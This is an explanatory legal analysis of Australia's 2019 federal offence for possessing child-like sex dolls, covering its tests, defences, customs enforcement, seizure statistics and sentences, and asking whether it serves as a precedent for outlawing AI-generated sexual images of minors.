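# Australia's ban on child-like sex dolls as a precedent for outlawing AI-generated sexual images of minors

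## The question and the legal terms it depends on

Australian law defines a child-like sex doll as a doll or other object, or part of one, that resembles a person under 18 and that a reasonable person would think likely to be intended for simulated intercourse. Customs officers have seized these dolls at the Australian border since at least 2013. In September 2019 the federal Parliament classified them as child abuse material, a legal category that also includes sexual images of minors. Possessing one now carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the maker copied a real child or that the owner ever harmed one.

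Image-generating software raises a similar problem, because it can produce a sexual picture that looks like a photograph of a minor who does not exist. The question is whether a legislature that can ban a doll for what it resembles and what it is for can also ban a realistic AI image for what it shows. Australia does ban such images, and its courts have already jailed people over them. It is less clear whether the doll ban is connected to the ban on images, which matters to anyone who wants to apply the Australian reasoning to another country or to the AI tools themselves.

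### Federal and state law

In Australia's federation, the states make most of the ordinary criminal law. The Constitution gives the federal Parliament power over listed subjects, including postal and telephone services, trade with other countries and external affairs. Federal offences about sexual material involving minors are therefore tied to areas the federal Parliament controls. Parliament of Australia's *Combatting Child Sexual Exploitation Legislation Amendment Bill 2019 Explanatory Memorandum* (2019), the government's official commentary on the bill that added dolls to these offences, lists those areas as the post, imports and exports, the conduct of Australians overseas, and the "carriage service", the statutory term for a telecommunications service such as the internet or a phone network.

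Australia's ban relies mainly on two federal statutes. The Criminal Code contains the general offences, and the Customs Act 1901 applies at the border. A case from June 2026 involved both. Australian Border Force's *Sydney man charged with alleged child-like sex doll offences* (2026) reports that officers intercepted an air cargo parcel that allegedly contained a doll, searched the addressee's home and allegedly found another. They charged him under the Code with possessing a child-like sex doll and under the Customs Act with importing "tier 2 goods", the class of prohibited imports with the heavier penalties. The import charge carries up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $825,000.

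State law also applies. In New South Wales, producing, disseminating or possessing child abuse material is a state crime with a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Books, Cartoons and Dolls Can Amount to 'Child Pornography'*. In 2019, Parliament preserved state doll offences so that each state could adapt its law to local conditions.

One defendant can break both state and federal law. *Victorian man jailed for producing almost 800 AI-generated child abuse images*, an Australian Federal Police release, describes a Melbourne man who used an AI program to make 793 realistic images. He pleaded guilty to one count of producing child abuse material under Victoria's Crimes Act and one count of transmitting child abuse material over a carriage service under the federal Criminal Code.

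This division of powers has left federal possession law wider for dolls than for images in one respect. Parliament of Australia's *Combatting Child Sexual Exploitation Legislation Amendment Act 2019* (2019) created a possession offence for each. The doll offence applies to possession anywhere in Australia, however the owner got the doll. The offence for pictures and other data applies only if the person used a carriage service to obtain or access the material. Once prosecutors prove that the defendant had the data and that it was child abuse material, the court presumes that it came over a carriage service unless the defendant proves otherwise. The treaty power probably explains this difference between the offences. The government presented the doll measures as a way of carrying out Australia's duties under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, and treaties fall within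 external affairs. State possession offences like the one in New South Wales need no telecommunications link.

### Possession, and what "illegal in itself" means

A possession offence makes it a crime to have something, whether or not the holder made it, bought it, sold it or did anything with it. This is simple for a doll, but Parliament had to define possession for digital files. Under the current Criminal Code (Parliament of Australia, 2026), a person possesses data if they have the computer or storage device that holds it, or if they control the data, even when it is on someone else's computer in another country.

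Under the doll offence, a court judges the doll's likely use from the doll itself, and the government's memorandum states that the owner's intention is irrelevant. Some other possession offences do depend on intention. For example, under the same part of the Code, possessing equipment that can alter the number identifying a mobile phone is a crime only if the holder intends to use it for that purpose.

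Possessing a child-like sex doll is *illegal in itself*, meaning that prosecutors do not have to prove that a real child was involved, that anyone was harmed or that the holder planned another crime. Federal law treats sexual images of minors the same way, but only if reasonable persons would find the image offensive in all the circumstances. There is no separate offensiveness test for dolls.

Prosecutors must prove that the defendant possessed the doll intentionally. The 2019 Act excuses police acting reasonably in the course of their duties, people whose possession assists law enforcement or the courts, and researchers with written approval from the responsible minister. A ban on possession does not depend on predicting what the owner will do. In *Border seizures reveal hidden risks of child‑like sex dolls*, Lark, Wigley and Berry (2026), academics who study seizures together with the Border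 Force, warn against treating possession "as automatic proof of future offending". They regard a doll as a risk indicator that may justify investigation. A legislature could agree with them and still make possession a crime, but it would need a reason that also applies to owners who never abuse a child.

### Child abuse material and child exploitation material

Australian cases use three names for much the same material. The federal *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Telecommunications Offences and Other Measures) Act (No. 2) 2004* used two of them. "Child pornography material" meant sexual depictions and descriptions of minors, and "child abuse material" meant depictions and descriptions of minors as victims of torture, cruelty or physical abuse. In 2019 Parliament dropped the first term and expanded the second to cover the same material. The government's reason was that the word "pornography"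 suggests consenting people doing something legal.

Some states use the term "child exploitation material" instead. Tasmania is one, as the charges in AFP's *Tasmanian man jailed four years for child abuse material offences* show, and Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Child Pornography and Child Abuse Material Offences Across Australia* lists South Australia as another. The two terms cover broadly the same ground, and officials use them interchangeably. In the Sydney doll case, an AFP officer described dolls as "legally classified as child exploitation material", although the federal category he was enforcing has a different name.

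The renaming reflects an assumption that the material records the abuse of a real child. AFP press releases end with a note to journalists on why "child abuse material" is the correct term, and the note states that every photograph or video captures an actual situation in which a child has been abused. Police attached the same note to their releases about AI images, although the statement is untrue of a picture that shows no real child. The legal definition still covers such a picture because it depends on how old the figure appears to be and does not require a real victim.

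### Synthetic images, altered images and AI tools

People use "AI-generated" for two kinds of image, and the difference matters more ethically than under Australian law. A *wholly synthetic image* shows no identifiable real child. An *altered image* is a picture of a real child that software has made sexual. That child has grounds for complaint, even if they never learn of the image.

The doll comparison fits wholly synthetic images best, since a typical doll does not portray a particular person either. It is much less useful for altered images, where a ban can rest on the wrong done to the child shown. The New South Wales definition of banned material, in AustLII's *New South Wales Consolidated Acts*, a free online collection of the state's statutes, explicitly includes material that someone has "altered or manipulated" to make a person appear to be a child or to create another banned depiction.

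It is not always clear whether AI-generated images involve real children. The Melbourne man fed both text and images into his program. A Victoria Police detective said of such offending generally that real children are sometimes used in making the pictures, most of them without knowing it, but police did not say how many of the 793 images showed an identifiable child. The number made no difference to the guilty plea, but it would matter to an argument about harm.

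An *AI tool* is the model or program that generates images, not the images themselves, and many such programs produce lawful images nearly all the time. A ban on the images does not settle how to treat someone who builds or adapts a program to make them. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the House of Representatives, sought to address that gap in the *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025*, which proposed new offences for creating, training or using technology that facilitates the production of child abuse material. The first half of the doll definition does not apply to a program, because a program does not resemble a child, but one can sensibly ask what a program is likely to be for.

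### From customs seizures to AI images in court

- **1 March 2005.** The federal offences that Parliament passed in 2004 take effect. They cover material depicting "a person, or a representation of a person" who appears to be under 18.
- **From 2013.** Customs officers seize dolls under the general import rules. IBTimes UK's *Australian customs cracking down on child sex dolls for paedophiles* reported 18 shipments since that year, and the news site Mamamia later put the total at some 25 dolls. The law then classed them as "objectionable goods", and importers already risked up to ten years in prison.
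- **20 September 2019.** The 2019 Act receives royal assent, the formal approval that makes a bill law. It creates the doll possession offence and adds dolls to the definition of child abuse material in both the Criminal Code and the Customs Act.
- **2019 to 2023.** Officers seize 86 dolls in the year to June 2020, according to NZ Herald's *Disturbingly detailed dolls are being ordered into New Zealand*, which despite its headline gives Australian figures. Lark and her colleagues cite government counts of 103 detections in 2020–21, 88 the next year and 29 the year after.
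- **26 March 2024.** The Supreme Court in Launceston, Tasmania, sentences a man to two years in prison for accessing and possessing child abuse material. His computer held hundreds of files, a significant share of them AI-generated. AFP's *Tasmanian jailed for possessing AI-generated child abuse material* calls it the first conviction of its kind believed to have occurred in that state. Both charges were federal.
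- **25 July 2024.** The County Court in Melbourne sentences the maker of the 793 images to 13 months.

The ban on images has covered invented figures since the 2004 Act, and Parliament did not change that wording to make the AI prosecutions possible, though the Tasmanian charge of possessing data did rely on an offence from 2019.

### Two meanings of "precedent"

The doll ban could be a precedent for banning AI-generated images either as a legal source, from which the image ban draws its authority, or only as a model for how to justify such a ban. Federal law already covered invented figures more than fourteen years before Parliament added dolls, so the doll ban could fail as a source and still succeed as a model. Both senses therefore need testing.

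On the first sense, the dates already suggest that the image rule did not grow out of the doll rule. According to the government's memorandum, the new paragraph on dolls was not intended to affect the existing parts of the definition. Courts had also dealt with invented figures without relying on the doll rule. In *McEwen v Simmons*, a case about cartoons of the children from *The Simpsons*, the New South Wales Supreme Court held that a "person" could be a fictional character, whether or not the drawing was realistic. When Detective Sergeant Aaron Hardcastle explained the Launceston conviction to the public, he listed AI images alongside online simulations, text stories, animations and cartoons, but did not mention dolls.

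The second sense does not require a link between the statutes. *Why are you against child sex abuse dolls and virtual AI porn*, by the Australian campaign group Collective Shout, covers both dolls and virtual imagery. Defenders call both victimless, and the group replies in each case that the product normalises the sexual abuse of children. That argument extends from dolls to images only if its reason is sound and applies equally to both. A legislature whose law covers neither would have to assess that reason itself, because Australia's definition has no legal force elsewhere.

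## How Australia's border force detects, assesses and seizes the dolls

The dolls come from abroad, so they must pass through the Australian Border Force, which runs customs and immigration control. A typical prosecution begins with an intercepted parcel. Brown and Shelling (2019), in *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls*, a review for the government's Australian Institute of Criminology, listed China, Hong Kong and Japan among the places where the dolls are made.

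### From parcel to charge

Officers examine sea, air and mail cargo, selecting consignments based on intelligence and risk. Some of that intelligence comes from other agencies. In October 2019 AUSTRAC, the federal financial intelligence agency, began a project with New South Wales police and PayPal to monitor payments connected with imported dolls. One referral led to the arrest of a South Australian man in January 2020. A court convicted him of possessing a doll in October 2021 and gave him a three-year prison sentence. AUSTRAC says that nobody else in Australia had been charged with that offence and convicted before him.

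An officer who opens a parcel has to decide whether the object meets the legal test, which since 2019 has depended on whether it resembles a person under 18 and is likely to be used sexually. Lark and colleagues describe products ranging from crude, cheap objects to customised silicone figures. Officers may have to weigh proportions, scale, facial features, materials and the seller's description. The government told Parliament that naming dolls in the Customs Act would give officers "certainty" about what the law prohibits. Parliament also expected some dolls to need a second opinion, since its memorandum says that an expert who holds a doll while helping police judge whether it resembles a child has a defence to the possession charge.

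Seven years later, Lark and her colleagues still see a need for guidance and training to help officers apply the test consistently. Their team, which includes researchers from Charles Sturt University, is working with the Border Force to find out how the dolls arrive, how officers could classify them better and who buys them. They say the force has never before given academics this level of data on the subject.

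Seizure rests on two laws. The Customs (Prohibited Imports) Regulations 1956 ban the goods, and section 233BAB of the Customs Act sets heavy penalties for the more serious ones, called tier 2 goods. The current *Customs Act 1901* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026) allows that class to include firearms, radioactive substances and counterfeit credit cards as well as child abuse material. The section's definition of child abuse material follows the Criminal Code, including the offensiveness test, which does not apply to dolls.

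To convict someone of importing tier 2 goods, prosecutors must prove that the person imported the goods intentionally and was reckless about whether they were tier 2 goods. Recklessness in federal criminal law means knowing of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the importer knew about the ban. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units, or both. The value of a penalty unit rises over time, so the maximum fine has increased from the $555,000 given in Australian Border Force's *Geraldton men charged over child-like sex doll importations* (2020) to $825,000 now.

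After a seizure, investigators usually get a warrant to search the addressee's home. The Australian Border Force's *Crackdown on child-like sex doll imports across NSW results in multiple arrests* (2025) reports that officers stopped one air cargo parcel in October 2024, then searched the address and charged a man on 11 November. They identified another in April 2025 and charged the addressee on 14 May. Seven warrants in New South Wales since late 2024 led to four arrests and two court summonses. In all three cases the force described, investigators also seized devices containing references to child abuse material.

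Prosecutors can choose between charges when customs intercepts a doll. The New South Wales men faced the tier 2 import charge. Police instead charged a Western Australian man with attempting to possess a doll that customs had stopped, and with possessing three others allegedly found at his home (Australian Federal Police, *WA man charged with alleged child-like sex doll offences*, 2025). A buyer whose doll never arrives can therefore face up to 15 years in prison for attempted possession under the Criminal Code, five more than for the import offence under the customs statute. The Western Australian man's case also moved more slowly than theirs. Officers intercepted the parcel in September 2024 and searched his house that October, but he was not due in court until a year later.

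Importing a single part of a doll is enough for a charge. The Australian Federal Police's *Perth man sentenced over child-like sex doll, child abuse material charges* (2020) describes a man who pleaded guilty to importing one such part. His one-year sentence, with release after four months, also covered an export charge and two counts involving files.

### Dolls as objectionable goods before 2019

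Before September 2019, the federal definitions did not mention dolls. Customs officers seized them as "objectionable goods", a broad class in the import regulations that also covers non-sexual material, such as goods that advocate terrorism (official statement, Federal Register of Legislation, 2020). Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Child Sex Dolls* (2017) put the maximum penalty for importing them without the required permit at ten years in prison and a $450,000 fine.

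Prosecutors could already use the tier 2 offence, because it covered what the law then called child pornography. *R v MB* (2019), LEAP Legal Software's machine-written summary of a New South Wales District Court judgment, describes a man who pleaded guilty to that offence over a doll that officers intercepted in June 2018, fifteen months before Parliament added dolls to the definition. The prosecution implied a more serious background, but the judge could not determine the man's motive beyond reasonable doubt and sentenced him only for the import. He received a sentence of two years and three months and left court on a good behaviour bond.

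New South Wales applied its own child abuse material offence to dolls. According to *Man in possession of child sex doll sentenced to imprisonment*, an account by the federal prosecution service (CDPP), police found the body of a doll at the home of a Sydney man who had ordered it through a Chinese company's Australian agent. The buyer and the agent both argued that state law did not cover dolls. A District Court judge disagreed, ruling that the definition of child abuse material in section 91FB of the state's Crimes Act could cover a doll. Both men pleaded guilty.

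Brown and Shelling report that the buyer was sentenced to two years and three months for possessing a doll, but his two main counts concerned other material. The doll was listed on a form of further offences that he admitted and the judge took into account. His appeal against the sentence was dismissed in May 2017. The ruling on dolls therefore rests on one trial judge's view, which other courts did not have to follow, and Brown and Shelling considered similar laws in other states largely untested.

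Both routes placed the doll in an existing legal category for depictions and descriptions of children. Until 2019, Australian lawyers were therefore extending the rules on images to dolls, as the dates of the statutes also suggest. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a guilty plea and a ruling that no higher court reviewed.

The older law also made cases hard to prove. Sydney Criminal Lawyers wrote that prosecutors often abandoned cases when the dolls were "insufficiently child-like" to establish the offence. An officer can seize a doll by judging how it looks, but a prosecutor has to prove its apparent age beyond reasonable doubt. This is difficult because a doll has no actual age and may combine a child's height with an adult's figure. In 2019 the government said that courts should consider the doll as a whole, and that adult features would not necessarily exempt it from the ban.

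The same article listed 126 seizures by state, including 82 in New South Wales, but only five import investigations that were before the courts or with prosecutors. It did not report how many cases were abandoned. Doubts about whether a doll resembles a child explain some of the gap between seizures and these five investigations, but police might also have been unable to identify some importers, and some seizures might have been too recent to have led to charges.

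In September 2019, during debate on South Australia's own doll bill, the state parliament heard that customs officers could seize dolls on arrival but that "there is a gap in the current legislative scheme" for any doll that got through (Parliament of South Australia, 2019). The new federal possession offence closed that gap nationwide.

### Why the seizure counts disagree

The published counts come from the Department of Home Affairs and the Border Force, which is part of the department, but they have mostly reached the public through research and news reports. Brown and Shelling obtained one count from the department, and Lark and her colleagues attribute three annual figures to it. NZ Herald and VICE reported numbers from the Border Force. The most recent Border Force figure, which is also the most recent overall, appeared in an ABC News report summarised by the Queensland University of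 Technology (QUT). Australian official years run from July to June.

| Period | Count | What officials counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 to June 2018 | 133 | Dolls detected, most of them in 2016–17 | Brown and Shelling |
| 2019–20 | 86 | Dolls seized | NZ Herald |
| 2019–20 | 138 | Dolls "and/or parts" | VICE |
| 2020–21 | 103 | Detections | Lark and colleagues |
| 2020–21 | 226 | Dolls "and/or parts" | VICE |
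| 2021–22 | 88 | Detections | Lark and colleagues |
| 2022–23 | 29 | Detections | Lark and colleagues |
| Year to October 2025 | 47 | Seizures | QUT |

The two figures for 2020–21 probably differ because they count different things. One detection can involve several dolls, and one doll can arrive as several parts. Australian Times (2020) reported a case from that year in which officers found parts of 11 dolls in three consignments. That could be counted as three detections, 11 dolls or a larger number of parts. The same difference would explain the previous year's figures of 86 and 138. Lark and her colleagues warn that the scale of the trade is "difficult to track consistently".

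Comparing the 226 with the later 47 would therefore suggest a collapse that may not have happened. Detections alone do fall over three years, but in July 2025 the Border Force described a "disturbing rise" in attempted imports. The earlier increase is also hard to interpret. *Australia's childlike sex doll epidemic continues to spread* (Athnasious, 2021) reported a 653 per cent surge over two years, which implies only about 30 dolls and parts in 2018–19. During those two years Parliament named dolls in the statute and AUSTRAC began watching payments. A Border Force superintendent suggested that the increase might reflect better investigation.

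These numbers count only what officers caught. Nobody has published an estimate of how many dolls got through, so the counts cannot show whether the ban has reduced imports or help predict whether a similar ban would reduce the number of AI images.

### The Forbes case

The case of Jason William Forbes, from Perth, is the strongest example of what a border seizure can achieve. In 2024 officers intercepted two dolls he had ordered to his own specifications. The sentencing judge found that they represented girls of about 11 or 12. The interception prompted a wider investigation, and police found extensive preparations to abduct and sexually abuse a child. In February 2026 a court sentenced Forbes to seven years and five months in prison.

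Lark and her colleagues use the case to argue for treating seizures as part of child protection, and they call the dolls an early warning signal. That description is fair, because the parcel led investigators to a serious plan before the buyer had carried it out. But the case does not show that the dolls gave him the idea, since he may have ordered them because of an interest he already had. The researchers also say the dolls did not prove he would go on to abuse a child.

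The Forbes case is also weak evidence about other buyers. It is one of several hundred recorded detections, and it drew attention because of what police found. The man in *R v MB* had also ordered a doll from overseas, and a psychological assessment put him at low risk of reoffending. To estimate how often a doll leads police to a planned attack, researchers would need to know what, if anything, investigators found after every seizure. The project with the Border Force could supply some of that information.

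Even if the warning were reliable, it would support only the import ban, because police can act on a suspicious parcel without a possession offence if the import is unlawful and they have grounds for a search.

### Files that cross the border and files that do not

Border law also applies to images. The customs definition covers "a document or other goods", and the Border Force treats files on a traveller's phone or laptop as imports. Australian Border Force's *Adelaide man charged over child abuse material import* (2026) reports that officers examined the devices of a man returning from Indonesia in June and arrested him for importing goods banned by regulation 4A, the rule on objectionable goods. Australian Border Force's *Newcastle man charged over thousands of alleged child abuse images and videos* (2026) reports that a man arriving from Thailand in May faced the same tier 2 charge as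 doll importers.

Australian Border Force's *Sydney man sentenced to two years' jail for importing child abuse material* (2026) reports that a traveller was sentenced in July to 28 months in prison after pleading guilty to importing tier 2 goods and to three Criminal Code offences. Because he pleaded guilty, the case is weak authority on whether a digital file counts as "goods", but it shows prosecutors using the doll provision's parent offence for data.

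Airport checks on devices are a larger operation than the seizure of dolls. The Australian Border Force stopped more than 435 potential child sex offenders at airports in 2024 and 2025, according to its *More than one a day* (2026). Some of these cases end without a trial. A student with 21 videos received a $660 infringement notice, lost his visa and had to leave the country, according to The Australia Today's *International student visa cancelled after child abuse material found on phone* (2026).

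AI images have already turned up in these checks. In January 2026, officers in Sydney stopped a Malaysian visitor whose phone allegedly held over 100 images of child abuse material, "including anime and AI-generated pictures". They cancelled his visa and sent him back, so no court considered whether the images met the customs definition. That definition, like the Criminal Code's, includes invented figures, so its wording would cover offensive images of this kind. Five months later, a Border Force inspector said of the Adelaide case that "every file represents the exploitation of a real child". Neither that statement nor the police note to journalists can be true of anime.

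The comparison with dolls fails for images generated at home in Australia, because nothing is imported. Australian Border Force's *Sydney man charged over alleged child-like sex doll importation* (2025) describes an October 2025 case in which officers at the Sydney mail facility found a doll in a parcel. Investigators then searched the addressee's home, where they allegedly found a significant amount of AI-generated material. They charged him with a tier 2 import offence for the doll and, under the Criminal Code, with one count each of possessing the digital material and producing it for use through a carriage service.

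Police went to the house only because of a parcel. If someone makes images but never orders a doll or travels with the files, customs officers have no foreign shipment to stop and nothing to inspect.

Both federal charges also depend on a carriage service, and the production offence requires an intention to use the material through one. A person who made images entirely offline and kept them would fall mainly under state law, which was the basis for Victoria's production charge against the Melbourne man.

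Dolls could get past customs, so Parliament made it a crime to possess one, wherever it came from. A country that wanted to follow Australia on AI images would get more use from the possession offence than from the import ban, because the offence does not depend on catching anything at the border.

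## The legal test for a doll: resemblance to a child and likely sexual use

The possession offence is section 273A.1 of the Criminal Code. Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026), the consolidated statute as of 18 February 2026, still lists it, followed by a section of defences and another that preserves state law. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant possessed a doll or other object, that the object resembles all or part of the body of someone who is or appears to be under 18, and that a reasonable person would think it likely that the object is meant for simulating sexual intercourse. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison.

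### Possessing a doll or other object

The offence covers dolls bought before the law changed, because Parliament applied the new section to every doll that a person still possessed after it took effect. In the South Australian case that began with AUSTRAC's payment monitoring, the man had allegedly bought a doll from a supplier in China in December 2018, nine months before the offence existed, according to the Australian Federal Police's *30-year-old man first in South Australia charged* (2020). Police found a doll at his home in January 2020 and charged him with possessing it.

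The words "or other object" extend the offence beyond complete dolls. In its explanatory memorandum to Parliament, the government wrote that it meant to include parts of dolls and objects that use emerging technology, "such as child-like sex robots". A robot falls within the section because of its body and likely use, regardless of the software that runs it.

Section 273A.1 does not mention the defendant's state of mind, so the Code's general rules apply. The person must intend to possess the object and be at least reckless about the features that make it illegal. A courier who carries a sealed parcel with no reason to suspect its contents would not be guilty.

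### Resemblance to a person under 18

The doll does not have to resemble a real child, and a doll with adult features can still be banned. The Parliament of Australia memorandum gives make-up as an example. It lists the doll's proportions, physical features and functionality as factors to consider, along with anything else that gives context to its purpose and apparent age. A court could presumably consider the seller's description under that last category.

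An English case shows why the government might have wanted to address dolls that mix child and adult features. In *R v DA*, heard at Chelmsford Crown Court in January 2018, the defendant was charged with importing such a doll. The judge accepted a defence argument that the evidence was too weak for a jury to convict. *Sarah Vine secures first acquittal in ‘child sex doll’ prosecutions*, an announcement by the defence barrister's chambers, Doughty Street, calls it the first acquittal in a prosecution over this kind of doll. An Australian prosecutor could answer the same argument with the government's guidance on mixed features. But that guidance is in the explanatory memorandum, not in section 273A.1 itself. Australian courts may consult the memorandum when the statute is unclear, but it does not bind them.

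### Likely use

According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the likely-use test concerns the doll's "function or capability", not its owner's plans. The test therefore applies equally to an owner who keeps a child-like sex doll as an ornament, or claims to, and one who uses it for sex.

The likely user also need not be the doll's owner. The clearest example is *State of Tasmania v Xinzhe Lin* (Geason, 2021), an import case decided under identical words in the Customs Act. The court sentenced an online trader who had imported 26 doll parts to sell on eBay. The judge accepted that the trader did not use such items and had no sexual interest in children, and described him as taking business advantage of "the predilections of others". The parts were still child abuse material, because a reasonable person would think that somebody was likely to use them sexually.

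The statute does not specify whose intention the reasonable person should consider, and the government's phrase "function or capability" is somewhat ambiguous. An object's function is what it is for, while its capability covers the far wider range of things someone could do with it. The word "likely" supports the narrower reading, based on function, because many ordinary objects can be misused but a reasonable person would not think misuse likely from looking at them. That reading also fits the government's assurance that the test keeps children's toys outside the offence.

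### Four objects under the test

The ban covers a doll only if it both resembles a child and is likely to be used for sex. A child-sized shop mannequin and a model for teaching children's medicine resemble a child but are unlikely to be used for sex, so the ban doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover a sex doll that resembles an adult, but it does cover one that resembles a child.

| Object | Does it resemble a person under 18? | Is simulated intercourse a likely use? | Is possession an offence? |
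|---|---|---|---|
| Child-sized shop mannequin | Yes | No, it displays clothes | No |
| Medical teaching model of a child | Yes | No, it trains doctors and nurses | No |
| Sex doll that clearly looks adult | No | Yes | No |
| Child-like sex doll | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Child mannequins and adult sex dolls are lawful because the offence covers only dolls that both resemble a child and are likely to be used for sex. This makes the offence narrower than "illegal in itself" might suggest.

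The medical model is the hardest of the lawful cases because it may be anatomically accurate. Teaching is not among the defences, so a hospital that owned one would have to rely on the likely-use test. That test should easily protect the hospital, because a reasonable person would not expect anyone to use a training model in a clinic sexually.

The federal test depends on the object itself, so an owner's private conduct does not turn an ordinary mannequin into a child-like sex doll. Queensland's offence is wider in this respect. Its definition, set out in Queensland Courts' *Possessing child abuse object* (2020), a guide for judges directing juries, covers an object if someone has used it in an indecent or sexual context, as well as one that a reasonable adult would think was intended for such use.

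### Paragraph (g) and the Customs Act

Besides creating a possession offence, the 2019 Act added a paragraph (g) to the definition of child abuse material in section 473.1 of the Criminal Code and another paragraph (g) to section 233BAB(4) of the Customs Act. Both repeat the resemblance and likely-use tests almost word for word. The government intended the two Code provisions to cover the same dolls, and wanted customs officers and police to treat those dolls alike.

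Section 273A.1 punishes only possession, and only in Australia, but older offences also apply to a doll that is child abuse material. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, these include advertising or ordering a doll over a carriage service, having one sent by post, and possession or production overseas by an Australian citizen or resident. The government gave the example of an Australian who travels to a country with no effective law against the dolls and possesses one there.

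Because paragraph (g) has no offensiveness test, a court does not weigh a doll's artistic merit or its medical or scientific character, as it would for sexual images and text. In the human rights statement that accompanied the bill, the government defended the offence of possessing data partly by pointing to the offensiveness test, and the doll offence by pointing to the likely-use test. Paragraph (g) would therefore not cover a sculpture of a child that was not likely to be used sexually, whatever its artistic merit.

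Judges have nonetheless continued to mention offensiveness in import cases. In the Tasmanian case, Geason found that the doll parts depicted a child in a way likely to offend a reasonable adult because of their likely sexual use. The phrase appears to come from regulation 4A, the import rule on objectionable goods. On his reasoning, the offensiveness requirement adds little, because any object that passes the likely-use test will be offensive for that reason. The possession offence does not include this requirement.

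AI-generated pictures fall under the definition's paragraphs on depictions and descriptions, not paragraph (g), which the government aimed at three-dimensional objects. The tests for depictions and descriptions differ from the test in paragraph (g).

### Few defences

Section 273A.2 provides defences for police, intelligence and security officers, approved researchers, and people who assist law enforcement, assist the courts or help monitor compliance with the law. Anyone other than a police, intelligence or security officer is protected only if their conduct is "of public benefit" and goes no further than that benefit requires.

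According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, the list of public benefits is exhaustive. The defences protect a judge, lawyer or witness who handles a doll in a trial, and an officer who seizes one under a warrant. An officer who takes the doll home might lose the defence. Motive does not count, and a researcher without the minister's approval has no defence.

A defendant who relies on one of these defences carries an evidential burden, which means they must point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility that the defence applies. Prosecutors must then disprove the defence. The government justified this rule by arguing that defendants know best why they have a doll.

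Queensland's defence covers more purposes than the federal list but puts a heavier burden on the defendant. According to Queensland Courts, the state accepts any genuine artistic, educational, legal, medical, scientific or public benefit purpose if the conduct was reasonable for that purpose, but the defendant has to prove the defence. In either system, a broad offence without a general excuse for legitimate uses would cause trouble. The federal list can be short because the likely-use test already excludes mannequins, toys and teaching models.

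### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen

States set their own age limits. South Australia's definition closely follows the federal one, except that the person the doll resembles must appear to be under 17 (Law Handbook, *Possession of child-like sex dolls*). The maximum penalty is also 15 years. Producing or disseminating the dolls is a separate offence, and both offences appear in the version of the state's criminal statute in force until 30 June 2026 (South Australian Legislation, 2026).

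Queensland's age limit is 16. Its offence of possessing a "child abuse object", in force since 15 September 2020, expressly covers robots. Under the statute, a doll qualifies if a reasonable adult would consider its "predominant impression" to be of a child, whatever adult characteristics it has. The federal government left this test to its memorandum.

These differences matter less than they might because section 273A.3 lets the federal offence operate alongside state law. A doll that appears to be 17 is outside the South Australian and Queensland definitions, but its owner in either state can still face the federal charge. The lower state age limits mainly affect which law prosecutors can use. Even specialists can confuse the limits. Lark and colleagues, in an article otherwise about the federal offence, describe the dolls as made to look like people under 17, the South Australian limit.

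### The first convictions

A Brisbane court sentenced a Queensland man for possessing child-like sex dolls on 21 April 2021, six months before the South Australian man was found guilty of the same offence. AUSTRAC describes the South Australian man as the first person in Australia charged with the offence and found guilty, but he may only have been the first person charged. Australian Federal Police's *46-year-old Queensland man sentenced for possessing child-like sex dolls* (2021) reports that customs officers found a doll in a shipment from China addressed to the Queensland man on 20 January 2020, and that police searched his home five days later. The court sentenced him to two years in prison but released him immediately on a two-year good behaviour bond of $2,000. He was sentenced on two counts of possessing a doll, one of attempting to possess a doll and one of possessing other material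 on a laptop.

The federal police said officers found six dolls at the house in that case, while The Independent reported two, which matches the number of possession counts. The newspaper also reported that the man admitted the charges and that the two dolls depicted girls of four or five, so the age limit of 18 was hardly in question.

Later sentences under section 273A.1 have included time in custody. The Australian Federal Police's *WA man jailed for child abuse related offences* describes a man who pleaded guilty to possessing two dolls and to a data offence, and had to serve 12 months. The Australian Federal Police's *Brisbane man jailed over possession of child abuse material and childlike sex doll* reports a sentence of 14 months and 15 days, with parole possible after two months and 15 days. The South Australian man's three-year sentence is the longest of these possession sentences.

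All of these possession cases also involved illegal images or files, so the sentences do not show what penalty a court would give for a doll alone. The same is true of some early import cases. The Australian Federal Police's *Singapore student sentenced over child-like sex doll & child abuse material* (2021) reports an 11-month term in Perth, with immediate release on a bond, for an import offence and a data offence together.

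The Tasmanian trader's case is more informative because the only charge concerned doll parts. He had imported them by sea container, and officers had already seized 14 similar pieces from an earlier consignment. Geason wanted a sentence that would deter others, but reduced it by about 20 per cent for the guilty plea. He set a term of 11 months, released the trader immediately on a $3,000 bond and did not place him on the sex offender register. The Perth student, who had also possessed illegal files, was placed on the register.

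These sentences are far below the 15-year maximum. The government chose that maximum to match the offences of possessing or producing child abuse material for use through the post or a carriage service, and to leave room for the worst case. The maximum also affects investigations, because federal police can generally seek a warrant to intercept communications only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least seven years. The 2019 Act added doll possession to the list of qualifying offences. It also allows emergency authorisation of surveillance devices in doll cases where evidence is about to disappear.

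### Dolls that might look 18

Most of those convicted in these cases pleaded guilty, so judges have rarely had to decide how the resemblance test applies to a borderline doll. In a contested case in Canberra, the Border Force intercepted a doll about 100 centimetres tall in September 2020, and prosecutors charged the buyer with importing tier 2 goods. He said he had wanted a "normal adult" doll and had not read the measurements.

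The Canberra Times' *Preoccupation with young dolls led to childlike sex doll import* reports that an investigator stood the doll in front of the jury and that prosecutors relied on the buyer's online searches. Justice David Mossop asked the jurors to decide whether the doll was child-like and, if it was, whether the buyer had been reckless about that when he ordered it, according to the newspaper's *Jury discharged in trial of accused childlike sex doll importer*. They could not agree after six hours. A jury at a second trial acquitted him, according to the newspaper's *Kambah man acquitted of childlike sex doll importation charge*.

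Juries do not give reasons, so the jurors may have doubted that the doll looked like a child, or they may have believed the buyer about his mistake. Either would be enough to acquit. The buyer's plans for the doll are irrelevant to its likely use, but his knowledge of its appearance can still decide whether he is guilty. This matters most for people who order online from a photograph and a list of dimensions.

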